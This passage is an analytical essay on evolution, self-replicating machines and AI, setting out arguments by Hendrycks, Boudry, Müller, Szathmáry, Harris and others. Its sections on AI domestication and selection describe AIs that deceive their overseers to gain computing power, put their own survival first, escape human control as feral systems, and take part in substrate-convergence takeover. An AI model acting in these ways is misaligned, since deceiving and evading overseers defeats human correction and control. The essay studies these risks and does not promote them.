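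Replicators also change their own surroundings. Suppose B doubles quickly because it takes parts from broken A's. It will spread while A's are common, but as it replaces them it will run out of parts, and its doubling time will no longer be 9 days. A third variant that takes parts from broken B's might then spread. A forecaster therefore has to predict the machines and their surroundings together. Ellen describes this as a loop in which code affects the world and the world affects which code persists, and concludes that the result becomes less "concretely predictable" with each cycle.

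### What selection makes easier to predict

Selection also makes some outcomes easier to predict, because traits that help with copying tend to spread. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Alexander Fleming warned that people who took too little penicillin would make their microbes resistant to it. Within a few years, resistant bacteria were a serious problem in hospitals. Fleming had evidence for his warning, since researchers had already bred resistant microbes in the laboratory, but he didn't need to know which mutations would occur or in which patient.

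An engineer could make a similar forecast about von Neumann's machines. Suppose that variant A carries equipment for doing useful work for people, and that building this equipment takes one day of every ten-day cycle. A machine that lost the relevant part of its tape would double every 9 days, just like B. Before releasing any machines, the engineer could predict that idle variants would spread unless something held them back. She could also plan to give raw materials only to machines that do their work, which would make idleness a disadvantage. But this would actually reward machines that *appear* to work, so variants that fooled the inspectors might spread instead.

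Forecasting which self-replicating machines will spread requires some independent knowledge of what helps a machine copy itself. The claim that "the variants that spread will be good at spreading" is true whatever happens, so it can't help anyone choose between forecasts. A forecast such as "variants that waste less metal will spread" could be false, and probably would be where metal is plentiful and energy is scarce.

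*The Selfish Machine* notes that AI systems may protect themselves and gather resources even if they did not evolve through selection, because both help with most goals. The forecast that future machines will protect themselves is therefore more secure, since it does not depend only on selection. However, finding a machine that protects itself would be weak evidence that selection had produced it.

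### Substrate-needs convergence

Ellen and the systems theorist Forrest Landry doubt detailed predictions but make a very definite forecast. They theorize that a general AI able to maintain itself would come under evolutionary pressure to expand until, in the words of *Substrate Needs Convergence*, it made the Earth "uninhabitable for biological life". They call this "substrate-needs convergence" because the machines would converge on whatever their physical material, or substrate, needs. The theory applies to AI that can, without human help, run the mines, factories and power stations that produce its parts.

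Will Petillo set out the argument in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), without saying whether he thought it was true. In slightly condensed form, it goes:

1. No system can sense, model and correct all of its effects on the world.
2. A self-sufficient machine system must keep repairing, replacing and upgrading its parts, which has effects that it can't foresee.
3. Some altered parts will happen to promote their own upkeep and growth more than the system intended.
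4. Selection favours these parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
5. Resisting this pressure would take more control than any system can have.
6. So the parts that best secure their own needs gradually replace the rest.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions, and the machines would have the advantage.
8. So the machines eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever goals they started with.

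Machine parts that happen to bring about the conditions for their own production become more common, even if no part of the system is planning for it. Ellen distinguishes this in *The Control Problem* (2023) from the danger that an AI will plan to gather resources because they help it reach its goals. The conditions that favor the parts may be deadly to people. For example, silicon melts at about 1,400 °C and chips run best when very cold, while a human body needs surroundings near room temperature.

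Ellen expects selection to have "mostly unpredictable consequences" and to cause human extinction within "at most hundreds of years". Landry estimates less than 500 years. These claims are compatible because some outcomes can be forecast even when the details leading to them can't. Petillo contrasts the predictable pressure of a gas with the paths of three bodies orbiting one another, where tiny errors grow exponentially and soon spoil any simulation. He suggests that the world may be more like the three bodies. Even so, if three stars of similar mass are moving in a close tangle, astronomers can expect that one will probably fly off eventually, though they can't predict the stars' paths for long.

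The claim that control is imperfect isn't enough to support the forecast. Ellen separates "uncontainability", meaning that nobody can guarantee to keep the risk of extinction below some acceptable level, from "convergence", meaning that the chance of extinction approaches certainty. The first doesn't imply the second, so Landry and Ellen also claim that selection pushes steadily in a lethal direction and that nothing can push back hard enough.

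### Could a machine system resist selection?

Petillo leaves the claim about insufficient control unproved. A reader asked for the proof in the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, and a defender of the argument replied that people would first have to understand its overall shape. Another commenter accepted that some errors are almost inevitable but denied that they must accumulate, arguing that people run some complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and that a superintelligence should be better at this than we are.

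A defender answered by citing the Boeing 737 Max that lost a panel covering an unused door in flight in January 2024. Two earlier crashes had already led to closer supervision, but the failure still got through, because control fails where nobody thought to look. The example is a good reason to doubt that any system can prevent every error, but it is weaker evidence that errors accumulate, since regulators then grounded similar aircraft and inspectors found loose bolts on some of them. Landry and Ellen need to show that some kind of error grows faster than anyone can find and remove it.

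Control doesn't always require prediction. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 °C without forecasting the weather, because it responds to temperature changes after they happen. A superintelligence might likewise keep the air breathable without foreseeing everything its factories would do. This works only if it knows what to measure and can act before the damage becomes irreversible. Ellen replies to such arguments that temperature and pressure are misleadingly easy cases, since people depend on innumerable other conditions. But people tolerate some variation in most of them, so a superintelligence wouldn't have to keep each one exactly right.

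Some critics think that careful copying would stop the process much earlier. In the comments on *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed*, one proposed that many copies of an AI could repeatedly check one another's software and shut down any copy that had changed. Ellen replied that such checks can catch a wrong digit but not harmful interactions between factories, because those have no correct original to compare with. The distinction is fair, but the checks could still protect the AI's goals, and an AI whose goals stayed the same could keep looking for harmful interactions and correcting them.

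Others ask how a single AI could evolve, since selection needs a population. Ellen answers that the population consists of the AI's parts, which wear out and need replacing, and the code stored in them. But a factory builds the replacement for a worn-out pump, and it can keep using the original design. Parts can spread against the AI's goals only if they influence or bypass the choice of design. Petillo compares them to cancer cells, most of which the immune system suppresses, though some survive and kill the patient. The comparison shows that selection can occur inside a well-controlled body. But the great majority of cancers die with the patient, and the human species has survived despite them.

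One reader of *Deconfusing AI and Evolution* objected that selection might act too slowly to matter. The reader pointed out that the second law of thermodynamics also makes human extinction inevitable, but over a period so long that nobody needs to plan for it, and expected a superintelligence to suppress errors so well that the effect of selection might not be measurable before the Sun dies. Ellen argues that it would happen faster, because machines could reuse software and factories that people had built, copy code almost instantly, and replace hardware in days or months, whereas people take decades to grow up. These reasons suggest that machines would evolve faster than animals, but they don't yield a figure of a few hundred years, and Ellen admits that he can't calculate the rates.

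He also cites the growth of energy use over the past thousand years. If that growth continued, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. But any technology that used that much energy would produce the same heat, whether or not it evolved, so this isn't evidence about the speed of selection.

If Landry and Ellen can foresee that parts will drift towards promoting their own growth, a superintelligence can foresee it too and watch for parts that do so. Ellen partly answers this objection by arguing that if the superintelligence removes the harmful parts it can detect, the ones it can't detect will multiply, just as viruses that escape our immune systems do. Whether the hidden parts would prevail depends on how quickly detection improves, which neither Ellen nor his critics have measured.

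The theory is most plausible where many machine systems already compete without effective control. Extinction would be a serious possibility there, but the argument doesn't show that it is certain. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, Roman Yen's summary of Landry's work, goes further and claims that any attempt to use general AI will eventually end all carbon-based life on the planet. For that to be true, every self-sufficient system would have to lose control of its parts, however carefully it was designed.

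### Which forecasts does selection undermine?

Selection is little help in predicting *whether* a singularity will happen. It favours intelligence only where intelligence helps machines make more copies of themselves, and thinking takes energy and equipment that a simpler machine could use to reproduce. Bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years without brains. Evolving machines could therefore spread across the Earth and escape human control without producing a superintelligence.

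If evolving machines led to a singularity, selection would make its date hard to predict, because the date would depend on variants that nobody had identified. Forecasters might still estimate how often useful variants would appear from past rates, as long as the machines and their surroundings hadn't changed too much. They would have more trouble predicting the route to a singularity, since an early accident could decide which of several designs became common. None of this would affect forecasts of a singularity that people brought about by designing better machines themselves.

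The argument is strongest against detailed descriptions of *what follows*. After thousands of generations, nobody could expect to know what the machines looked like, how they worked or what they did besides reproduce. But a forecaster who knew that they competed for sunlight could reasonably expect them to cover a large area.

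## Must machines that copy themselves evolve?

The argument that selection makes the future unpredictable depends on copies that vary, changes that build up over generations, and competition that nobody controls. Each of these conditions can be disputed. An engineer might build machines whose altered copies never work, or machines that copy their plans with almost no errors. The machines' owners might decide which ones reproduce, or a single powerful agent might end the competition.

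### Machines designed not to evolve

Drexler doubted that a machine able to copy itself could also evolve. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he wrote that building a self-copying molecular system with the capacity to evolve "would be a distinct and challenging goal". He thought mechanical replicators were more brittle than living ones. Molecules in a cell drift until they meet others they fit, so the cell can often keep working with an extra or slightly altered protein. In a factory, each part has its own place, so a gear that is slightly too big will jam, and an extra gear has no shaft to turn on. Nearly every alteration would therefore stop the machine from reproducing.

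Freitas and Merkle turn this into advice, under the heading "Design for Nonevolvability". Von Neumann wanted his machines to be able to evolve, so an engineer who wants to prevent evolution can reverse his choices. He preferred the tape to hold a recipe, which lists the steps for building the machine, rather than a blueprint, which shows where each part goes. A recipe might include the line "add a wheel every metre for six metres". If a copying error changes the six to a seven, the next machine is longer and has an extra wheel in a sensible place. A blueprint would give the position of each wheel separately, so one error would move one wheel, probably to somewhere useless. An error might occasionally move the wheel somewhere slightly better, so a blueprint doesn't rule out evolution, but it makes large changes that still work much rarer.

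Von Neumann also gave his machine a constructor that could build anything the tape described. Freitas and Merkle suggest leaving this ability out. A machine that can make only the parts for its own offspring can't build a very different descendant, even if an altered tape describes one. The engineer would still have to watch the tools, because they carry information too. If a worn mould casts slightly larger parts, and the next machine uses those parts to make its own mould, later generations could inherit the change without any error on the tape.

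Merkle has also proposed keeping the plans outside the machines. In his "broadcast architecture", a central computer transmits the building instructions, and the replicators carry out each step as they receive it. Damage to one machine can't alter the instructions its copies follow, and the operators can stop all reproduction by switching off the transmitter.

Taylor and Dorin explain in *The Next Evolution* that a replicator can be simpler if it leaves more of the work to its surroundings, but it can then reproduce in fewer places. A replicator that carries more of the know-how itself can reproduce more widely, but more of the process is then open to mutation. Broadcast instructions would suit a factory on Earth much better than a probe near another star, which would have to wait years for each message.

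Ordinary computer viruses show that replicators can spread without evolving. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that some viruses leave far more copies than others, but most have no source of mutations. New strains usually appear because a programmer wrote them.

If an engineer makes evolution difficult but not impossible, it may become easier over time. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short, repetitive stretch of DNA that mutated very easily, which let its descendants switch back and forth quickly. Selection had increased the bacteria's evolvability. But the bacteria could already evolve when the experiment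 began, so the result doesn't show that a machine with no heritable variation would acquire some.

If nonevolvable designs work, replication alone doesn't make the future unpredictable, provided that nobody replaces them with more adaptable ones.

### How faithful would the copies be?

If a machine miscopies each digit of its tape with probability *u*, independently of the other digits, the chance that it copies a tape of *L* digits perfectly is (1 − *u*)^*L*. For a tape of a billion digits and an error rate of one in a billion, this is about 37 per cent, so most copies contain at least one error. With the same tape and an error rate of one in 10²⁰, only about ten in a trillion copies contain an error.

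Living cells are closer to the first case. Boudry and Friederich report that a cell initially miscopies about one letter of DNA in 100,000, and that proofreading and repair generally reduce the error rate to no more than one in ten billion. At that rate, a cell would copy three billion letters perfectly about 74 per cent of the time.

Machines could do much better by keeping three copies of the tape and following the majority at each digit. If each copy has a one in ten billion chance of being wrong at a particular digit, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. This assumes the errors are independent, but a faulty reading device could put the same error into all three copies.

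Even very rare errors can matter if there are enough machines. Suppose that only ten copies in a trillion are altered, and that one alteration in a thousand helps a machine reproduce. A helpful alteration will then occur about once in every 10¹⁴ copies. That many machines would weigh only 100 grams if each weighed a trillionth of a gram, but 10¹⁴ copies of NASA's proposed 100-ton lunar factory would weigh as much as a large asteroid. Careful copying is therefore a much better safeguard for large machines than for microscopic ones. Evolution also requires more than one helpful change, and the altered machines would normally have to make about another 10¹⁴ copies before the next one occurred.

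Too many errors can also prevent evolution. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that there is a limit, now called the error threshold, beyond which selection can't preserve even the best version of a replicator. Suppose the best version leaves σ times as many offspring as the others do on average. Only a fraction (1 − *u*)^*L* of its offspring are perfect copies, so (ignoring the rare errors that undo earlier ones) it keeps its place in the population only if

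σ(1 − *u*)^*L* > 1, or roughly *L* < (ln σ)/*u*.

If the best version reproduces twice as fast as the others and one digit in a billion is miscopied, the best version can persist only if its tape has fewer than about 693 million digits. With a billion digits, only about 37% of its copies are perfect, so it makes 2 × 0.37 = 0.74 perfect copies for each copy that another version makes, and its share of the population shrinks. Only digits that affect how well the machine reproduces count toward this limit, so a longer tape could survive if much of it didn't matter. To improve by selection, a population needs some copying errors to produce improvements, but few enough that the improvements are preserved.

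Copying errors also affect which designs win, so a forecaster can't pick the winner from copying speed alone. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) reviews a standard model of this effect, called "survival of the flattest". A design sits on a narrow peak if small changes ruin it and on a broad one if it tolerates them. Suppose designs can vary in two ways, and a typical mutation is as large as the width of the narrow peak. Harris's formula then gives a design on that peak only 38 per cent of the growth it would have without errors, because so many of its offspring fall off the peak. On a peak ten times as broad, a design keeps 90 per cent. A fragile machine that would leave ten offspring without errors would therefore lose to a sturdy one that would leave five, because errors reduce their effective numbers to 3.8 and 4.5.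 Experiments with viruses have confirmed the general effect.

### The missing probes

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler used self-replicating machines to argue that we are alone. He thought an advanced civilisation would send out probes that copied themselves from one star to the next. Since we see no such probes, he concluded that no such civilisations exist. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied in 1983 that intelligent beings would refuse to build such probes. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, they reasoned that the probes would spread like a virus, endanger their makers, and by now have consumed a huge fraction of the galaxy's raw materials.

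The dispute depended heavily on how fast the probes would multiply, and Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate than Tipler did. The catastrophe Sagan and Newman feared, like the one Joy feared, doesn't require copying errors, but errors affect whether the probes' makers could prevent it.

A biologist commenting on the Centauri Dreams article suggested limiting how many times the probes can copy themselves, much as human cells typically stop dividing after about 40 doublings. Thirty-seven doublings would turn one probe into about 137 billion, enough to visit a large share of the galaxy's stars. Suppose the instruction to stop takes up 1,000 digits of the tape and any error in it removes the limit. At an error rate of one in a billion per digit, making 100 billion probes would remove the limit on about 100,000 separate occasions. At one in 10²⁰, the chance of this happening even once would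 be about one in a million. Selection would strongly favour any probe that lost the limit, because it would go on copying itself after the others had stopped. Cancer cells escape the limit on cell division in a similar way.

These figures count only errors made during copying. A probe might travel for thousands of years between stars while radiation damaged its tape, so it would have to keep checking and repairing its plans. The makers also couldn't recall a runaway probe once it was light-years away.

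The fact that we have seen no probes is little evidence about whether replicators must evolve. There may be nobody to build them, or the builders may be as cautious as Sagan and Newman supposed. Freitas pointed out in 1983 that a lack of visible damage rules out only civilisations whose technology spreads like a cancer, so probes that do no such damage could have escaped our notice.

### Why people might want machines to evolve

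Someone may decide that building machines that can evolve is worth the risk. Taylor and Dorin argue that no designer can foresee every situation a robot will meet in the real world, and that decades of robotics suggest it is easier to let machines adapt. Other researchers want evolving machines in order to study the origin of life, fill virtual worlds with creatures, or see how machines might develop goals of their own. Taylor and Dorin still expect that controllable replicators with little capacity to evolve will become practical sooner than evolving ones.

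An engineer can get some adaptability without evolution by letting each machine learn during its lifetime. If its offspring start with blank memories, they don't inherit what it has learned. But the engineer would be tempted to copy the parent's memory too, to save the time and expense of teaching each new machine. Whatever the parent had learned, including any bad habits, would then be heritable.

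Evolving machines might be dangerous well before they were intelligent. *Robot Evolution* suggests that physical robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm, especially if large numbers of them cooperated as ants and wasps do. Taylor and Dorin add that even very simple replicators could deprive living things of materials, energy and space.

Because someone could make replicators evolve deliberately, a safe design isn't enough unless everybody uses it. If a hundred groups can build replicators, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of choosing an evolvable design, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. The argument for unpredictability then depends on the least cautious builder rather than on any law about replicators.

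### Wild animals or farm animals?

At present, people decide which AI systems to keep, copy and improve. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recalls a meeting at which the biologist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. Its author objected that this couldn't happen unless computers learned to replicate entirely without human help. That is too strict a condition for evolution, since wheat and dogs have evolved a great deal while people controlled their reproduction. But human control may still affect what computers evolve into.

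Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, is pessimistic about this. According to Boudry and Friederich, his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues roughly as follows:

1. There are many AI systems, and they differ from one another.
2. Some leave more successors than others, and the successors keep some of their features.
3. Variation, differences in reproductive success and heredity are all that natural selection requires.
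4. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves mainly among relatives or between creatures that can return favours, and advanced AIs are unlikely to be in either position with us.
5. Competition pushes companies and governments to adopt the most effective AIs and to give them more autonomy, and the most effective AIs will tend to be deceptive and hungry for power.
6. So advanced AIs will probably put their own survival first and come to dominate us.

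Hendrycks uses selection to make a forecast, as Fleming did when he warned about penicillin. If he is right, we can expect future AIs to be selfish, even though we can't know what they will look like.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the three conditions for natural selection, but they deny that the forecast follows, because the conditions are minimal. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has described several respects in which a population can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical case, copying is faithful but imperfect, changes are mostly small, creatures that differ slightly reproduce about equally well, and their success depends on their own traits rather than luck. Boudry and Friederich add that such creatures inherit their traits from only a few parents. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from many rival systems, sometimes start again with a new design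 and, most importantly, make their choices with some idea of what they want.

They think domestication, in which people control reproduction, is a better comparison. Many dog breeders have prevented aggressive dogs from breeding, so competition among those dogs has favoured meekness. This is selection by Hendrycks's definition, but it has produced the opposite of what he expects. Other breeders have deliberately produced fighting dogs. An army could likewise make domesticated AIs dangerous by selecting them for killing, but the danger would be intended.

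Market competition doesn't have to favour dangerous products either. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because customers cared about safety and partly because governments regulated it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and because its makers don't understand well how it works. But they argue that breeders controlled what they were selecting for without knowing how heredity worked at the molecular level. One of their own examples shows the limits of this argument. Potato breeders had complete control over which plants reproduced, but they still sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident.

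### Evolutionary biologists join the argument

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI", or AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral machines, but the biologists think domestication is much less secure than Boudry and Friederich do.

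Farmers select cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, which don't help them escape, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help the systems escape. This is the main objection in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The summary adds that a replicator doesn't need much intelligence to manipulate others, since the rabies virus alters the behaviour of mammals and has no brain.

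Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have spent decades selecting chess programs for greater ability without making them harder to control. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for freedom. But chess programs have no information about their operators, and skill at chess wouldn't help them escape. The biologists' objection requires only a few systems that tend to escape for some other reason, and greater general ability would make those systems more likely to succeed.

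They also object that nobody controls AI reproduction centrally. Anyone can copy and modify a system whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company may select for obedience, while other people select for keeping users hooked or getting past filters. Boudry answers that dogs also had thousands of breeders, who bred them for many different traits. He concludes that having many selectors makes it *less* likely that all AIs will become selfish. That seems right, but it also makes prediction harder, because a forecaster would have to know what thousands of people wanted and which of their systems would spread furthest.

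Deception is a harder problem for the comparison with domestication. Boudry and Friederich argued that an AI would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness evolves. Harris's model, which avoids this circularity, has AIs design their successors while people decide how much computing power each AI receives. If misleading those people gets an AI more computing power, selection favours deception as well as real ability, even if no AI starts out selfish. Boudry agrees that blind evolution could produce deception without intent. He says AI companies retrain their systems when they notice deceptive behaviour, but this works only against the deception they notice. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for fooling a judge.

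Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point to another weakness of breeding. As systems become more complex, people have to judge them by how they behave in tests, and tests can miss rare disasters. For example, a system that fails catastrophically once in a million uses has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 100,000 tests in a row, but it would fail about a thousand times in a billion uses.

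Both sides think that feral AIs would be dangerous and hard to eliminate, because imperfect control would favour the machines best at evading it. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither wins permanently. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He mentions as an exception that our ancestors wiped out several species of large animals, but he thinks feral AIs would be different because they would face well-behaved AIs working for us. This assumes that the well-behaved AIs remain both capable and loyal.

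The two sides still disagree mostly about how close we are to losing control of how AI systems reproduce. The biologists cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own coding agents, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have successors. Müller and colleagues answer that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, and that we shouldn't wait for certainty when the possible harm is so great. The size of the possible harm is a reason to take precautions, but it doesn't make the harm more likely.

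In the letter *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose five checks that would make the question easier to settle: whether a system can make new instances of itself, whether its memories or code persist in them, whether it can alter what it passes on, whether something favours some versions over others, and whether it can reach outside resources. A system with all five properties could start a lineage, even if it were less capable than one that people copied by hand. Auditors could look for these properties before any evolution happened.

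A system's past would still matter after it escaped. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, shows that domestication isn't always one-way. But one of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs still have many of the traits that people bred into their ancestors. We might therefore predict the first generations of feral AIs fairly well from the systems that escaped, but our predictions would get worse as selection changed later generations.

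### Would the competition end?

Selection between agents stops if there is only one agent. Bostrom, who had already doubted that there would be several competitors, later used the word "singleton" for a single decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton could choose which machines to copy and could destroy any that multiplied without permission. Its future would depend on its goals, as in his track hypothesis. A singleton would remove most of the unpredictability that comes from evolution, but people would still have Vinge's problem of predicting what a much greater mind would do.

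Yudkowsky claimed in 1998 that superintelligent design would override evolution. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument from history. Human intelligence has already taken over much of natural selection's work through breeding, medicine and technology, so they ask why a superintelligence would submit to a "bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution". But a superintelligence that plans its successors is still subject to selection while it has rivals. If it limits how many copies it makes and a rival doesn't, the rival's copies will become more common.

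In Harris's model, design and selection can operate together. An AI's long-run success depends on how good its descendants are at designing successful descendants of their own. Suppose one AI makes three successors, each of which only replaces itself from then on, and another makes two, each of which makes two more, and so on. After ten generations, the first has three descendants and the second has 1,024.

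Reproductive success doesn't have to increase in this model. If each AI designs only one kind of successor, there are no variants to select among, and every generation could be less successful than the one before. But Harris proves that success approaches the highest level the AIs can reach if there is a limit on how successful any AI can be and every AI has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. A forecaster could then predict how well the AIs would eventually score on whatever earned them computing power without knowing their designs, but she couldn't conclude that they would be safe. Harris finds that disasters remain possible even at the highest level of success if success doesn't fully determine how much good or harm an AI does and there is no limit to the harm. The model leaves out communication between AIs, so they can't agree to stop competing.

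A singleton that spread through space might struggle to stay united. An order sent across the galaxy would take roughly 100,000 years to arrive, so distant copies would have to share the singleton's goals without supervision. Careful copying could preserve those goals for a very long time, but the copies would also need to learn and perhaps redesign themselves, and either could change their behaviour. Suppose one altered fleet travelled at 51 per cent of the speed of light and the others at 50 per cent. After a thousand years it would be ten light-years ahead and would reach new stars first. If the singleton failed to prevent such changes, fast travellers would probably fill the edge of its territory, whatever it had originally intended.

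Competition can also end within a group and continue between groups. Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg speculate that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. They compare this with the ancient union of two microbes that led to complex cells. The partners in such a union depend on each other to reproduce, so they have less to gain by competing. But complex cells kept competing with other cells, and combinations of humans and AI might compete with one another too.

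## What have experiments with evolving replicators shown?

Nobody has built the self-copying factories and probes that these arguments describe, but researchers have watched bacteria and computer programs evolve for thousands of generations. They have sometimes rerun part of that evolution to see whether it turned out the same way.

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and playing it again from some distant point. He thought the result would be a very different living world. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, replied that evolution can take many routes but reach only a limited number of outcomes, and pointed to the many unrelated species that have evolved similar features. Microbiologists can run Gould's experiment on the microbes in a flask, though not on a whole planet.

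### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day researchers move one hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before they run out of glucose. That takes about 6.6 generations, since 2^6.6 is roughly 100. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can later thaw and grow again. The populations started out the same and have been treated the same, so any differences between them come from chance, mostly in which mutations occurred and in what order.

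To measure fitness, the researchers grow evolved bacteria together with a reference strain, count both at the start and the end, and divide the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the reference strain's. A population with a fitness of 1.5 relative to its ancestor doubles three times while the ancestor doubles twice.

Wiser and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, fitted two formulas to 50,000 generations of these measurements. If *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations, the best fits were:

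- **Hyperbola:** *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431)
- **Power law:** *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950

Both curves rise steeply and then flatten. The hyperbola never goes above 1.7007, while the power law has no ceiling and passes that value after about 52,000 generations. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both curves to data from only the first 20,000 generations, the hyperbola underestimated the later gains and the power law predicted them accurately.

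Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then checked the same formulas against another 10,000 generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with bacteria from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a fitness gain of 1.3 per cent and the power law 3.9 per cent. The actual gain was 5.1 per cent. The power law's prediction was much closer, though it was too low by slightly more than chance would easily explain.

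This is a success for prediction, since nobody needed to know which mutations would occur or why the curve flattens. According to *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), the slowing curve alone does little to distinguish between rival explanations, including some in which mutations don't affect one another directly. Without a full explanation, it is hard to say when the curve will stop making accurate predictions. The power law gives a fitness of only about 2.25 after a million generations, which would take some 400 years, so that forecast can't be tested soon.

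The forecast also covers only relative fitness, and *The stagnation paradox* points out that higher relative fitness doesn't mean a strain would grow faster on its own. Evolved populations actually produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows in a separate flask, partly because the evolved cells are larger. The ranking of strains can also depend on how researchers calculate fitness, as Fink and Manhart (2026) show in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*. Suppose one mutant doubles seven times while the original strain doubles four times, and another mutant doubles four times while the original strain, short of food, doubles only twice. The first mutant has the larger lead in doublings, three against two, but the second has the higher growth ratio, 2 against 1.75, so which mutant counts as fitter depends on the measure.

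Populations with nearly the same fitness can also differ greatly in other ways. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population became about 70 per cent fitter over 50,000 generations, and that two typical populations differ in fitness by only a few per cent. Yet half of the populations evolved unusually high mutation rates. In one flask, two kinds of bacteria have coexisted for over 40,000 generations because one is better at using glucose and the other at using acetate, which the bacteria release as waste.

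### An unexpected meal

On 25 January 2003 a researcher found one of the twelve flasks much cloudier than the rest. Earlier cloudy flasks had always been contaminated, so the team discarded the culture and restarted it from a frozen sample. Three weeks later it turned cloudy again, and the researchers found that the bacteria were *E. coli* feeding on citrate. The medium had always contained plenty of citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't use it as food when oxygen is present.

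Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, examined the frozen samples. They found no citrate users at generation 31,000, but about 0.5 per cent of the bacteria could use citrate at generation 31,500. The share rose to 19 per cent by generation 32,500 and then fell to about 1 per cent at 33,000, probably because a rival lineage had become better at using glucose. The citrate users then became much better at using citrate, and the population grew several-fold, although an observer at generation 33,000 might reasonably have predicted that they would die out.

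Lenski's team had considered that a citrate-using mutant might appear, and another biologist had reported one in a different *E. coli* strain in 1982. Citrate use was therefore not the kind of novelty that Kauffman thinks nobody can list in advance. But the team couldn't predict whether it would evolve, when, or in which flask. Each population had already gone through billions of mutations, enough for nearly every single-letter change to its DNA to have occurred many times.

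Blount and colleagues considered two explanations for the long wait. If citrate use needed one extremely rare mutation, bacteria from any generation should have had the same tiny chance of evolving it. If it depended on earlier mutations, bacteria from later generations should have had a better chance. The researchers tested this by restarting evolution from samples of different ages:

- They grew 72 populations under the original conditions for about 3,700 generations, and four evolved citrate use.
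- They spread bacteria on 340 plates that offered citrate as food, and five plates produced citrate users.
- They repeated the plate experiment with 2,800 cultures, or about 40 trillion cells in all, and found eight more cases.

None of the 17 cases of citrate use came from a sample older than generation 20,000. All nine cases in the two smaller experiments came from generation 30,500 or later, although those generations supplied fewer than half of the starting samples. An earlier change in this population had therefore made citrate use more likely to evolve. Even so, fewer than one in a hundred attempts from generation 20,000 onwards succeeded.

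Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, deny that the result depended on rare earlier mutations. When they grew another strain of *E. coli* with citrate as its only source of carbon, citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations. They argue that Lenski's strain took longer because it has a broken gene, so it needed two changes to use citrate efficiently. They estimate that both would occur together in about one cell in 10¹⁴, roughly the number of cells the experiment had produced by then.

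This would explain the long wait, but history still matters. The broken gene is an accident of the strain's past, and a lineage that already has one of two necessary changes is far more likely to end up with both. The dispute is also partly about the meaning of "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) notes that biologists use the word both for an event that is merely unlikely and for one that becomes likely only after something else has happened. Citrate use in Lenski's flask seems to fit each meaning in part.

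Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, add that a mutation for weak citrate use could arise at any time. Whether it spread depended on the bacteria's other genes and on how much their rivals were improving, so knowing the date of the mutation would not have been enough to predict its success.

Minnich and Hovde's results show that an innovation can be predictable in one setting and unpredictable in another. A microbiologist can expect citrate users within weeks if she starves their strain of everything except citrate, but not in her lifetime if she feeds Lenski's strain a little glucose every day. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment* reports that none of Lenski's other eleven populations had evolved citrate use after 70,000 generations.

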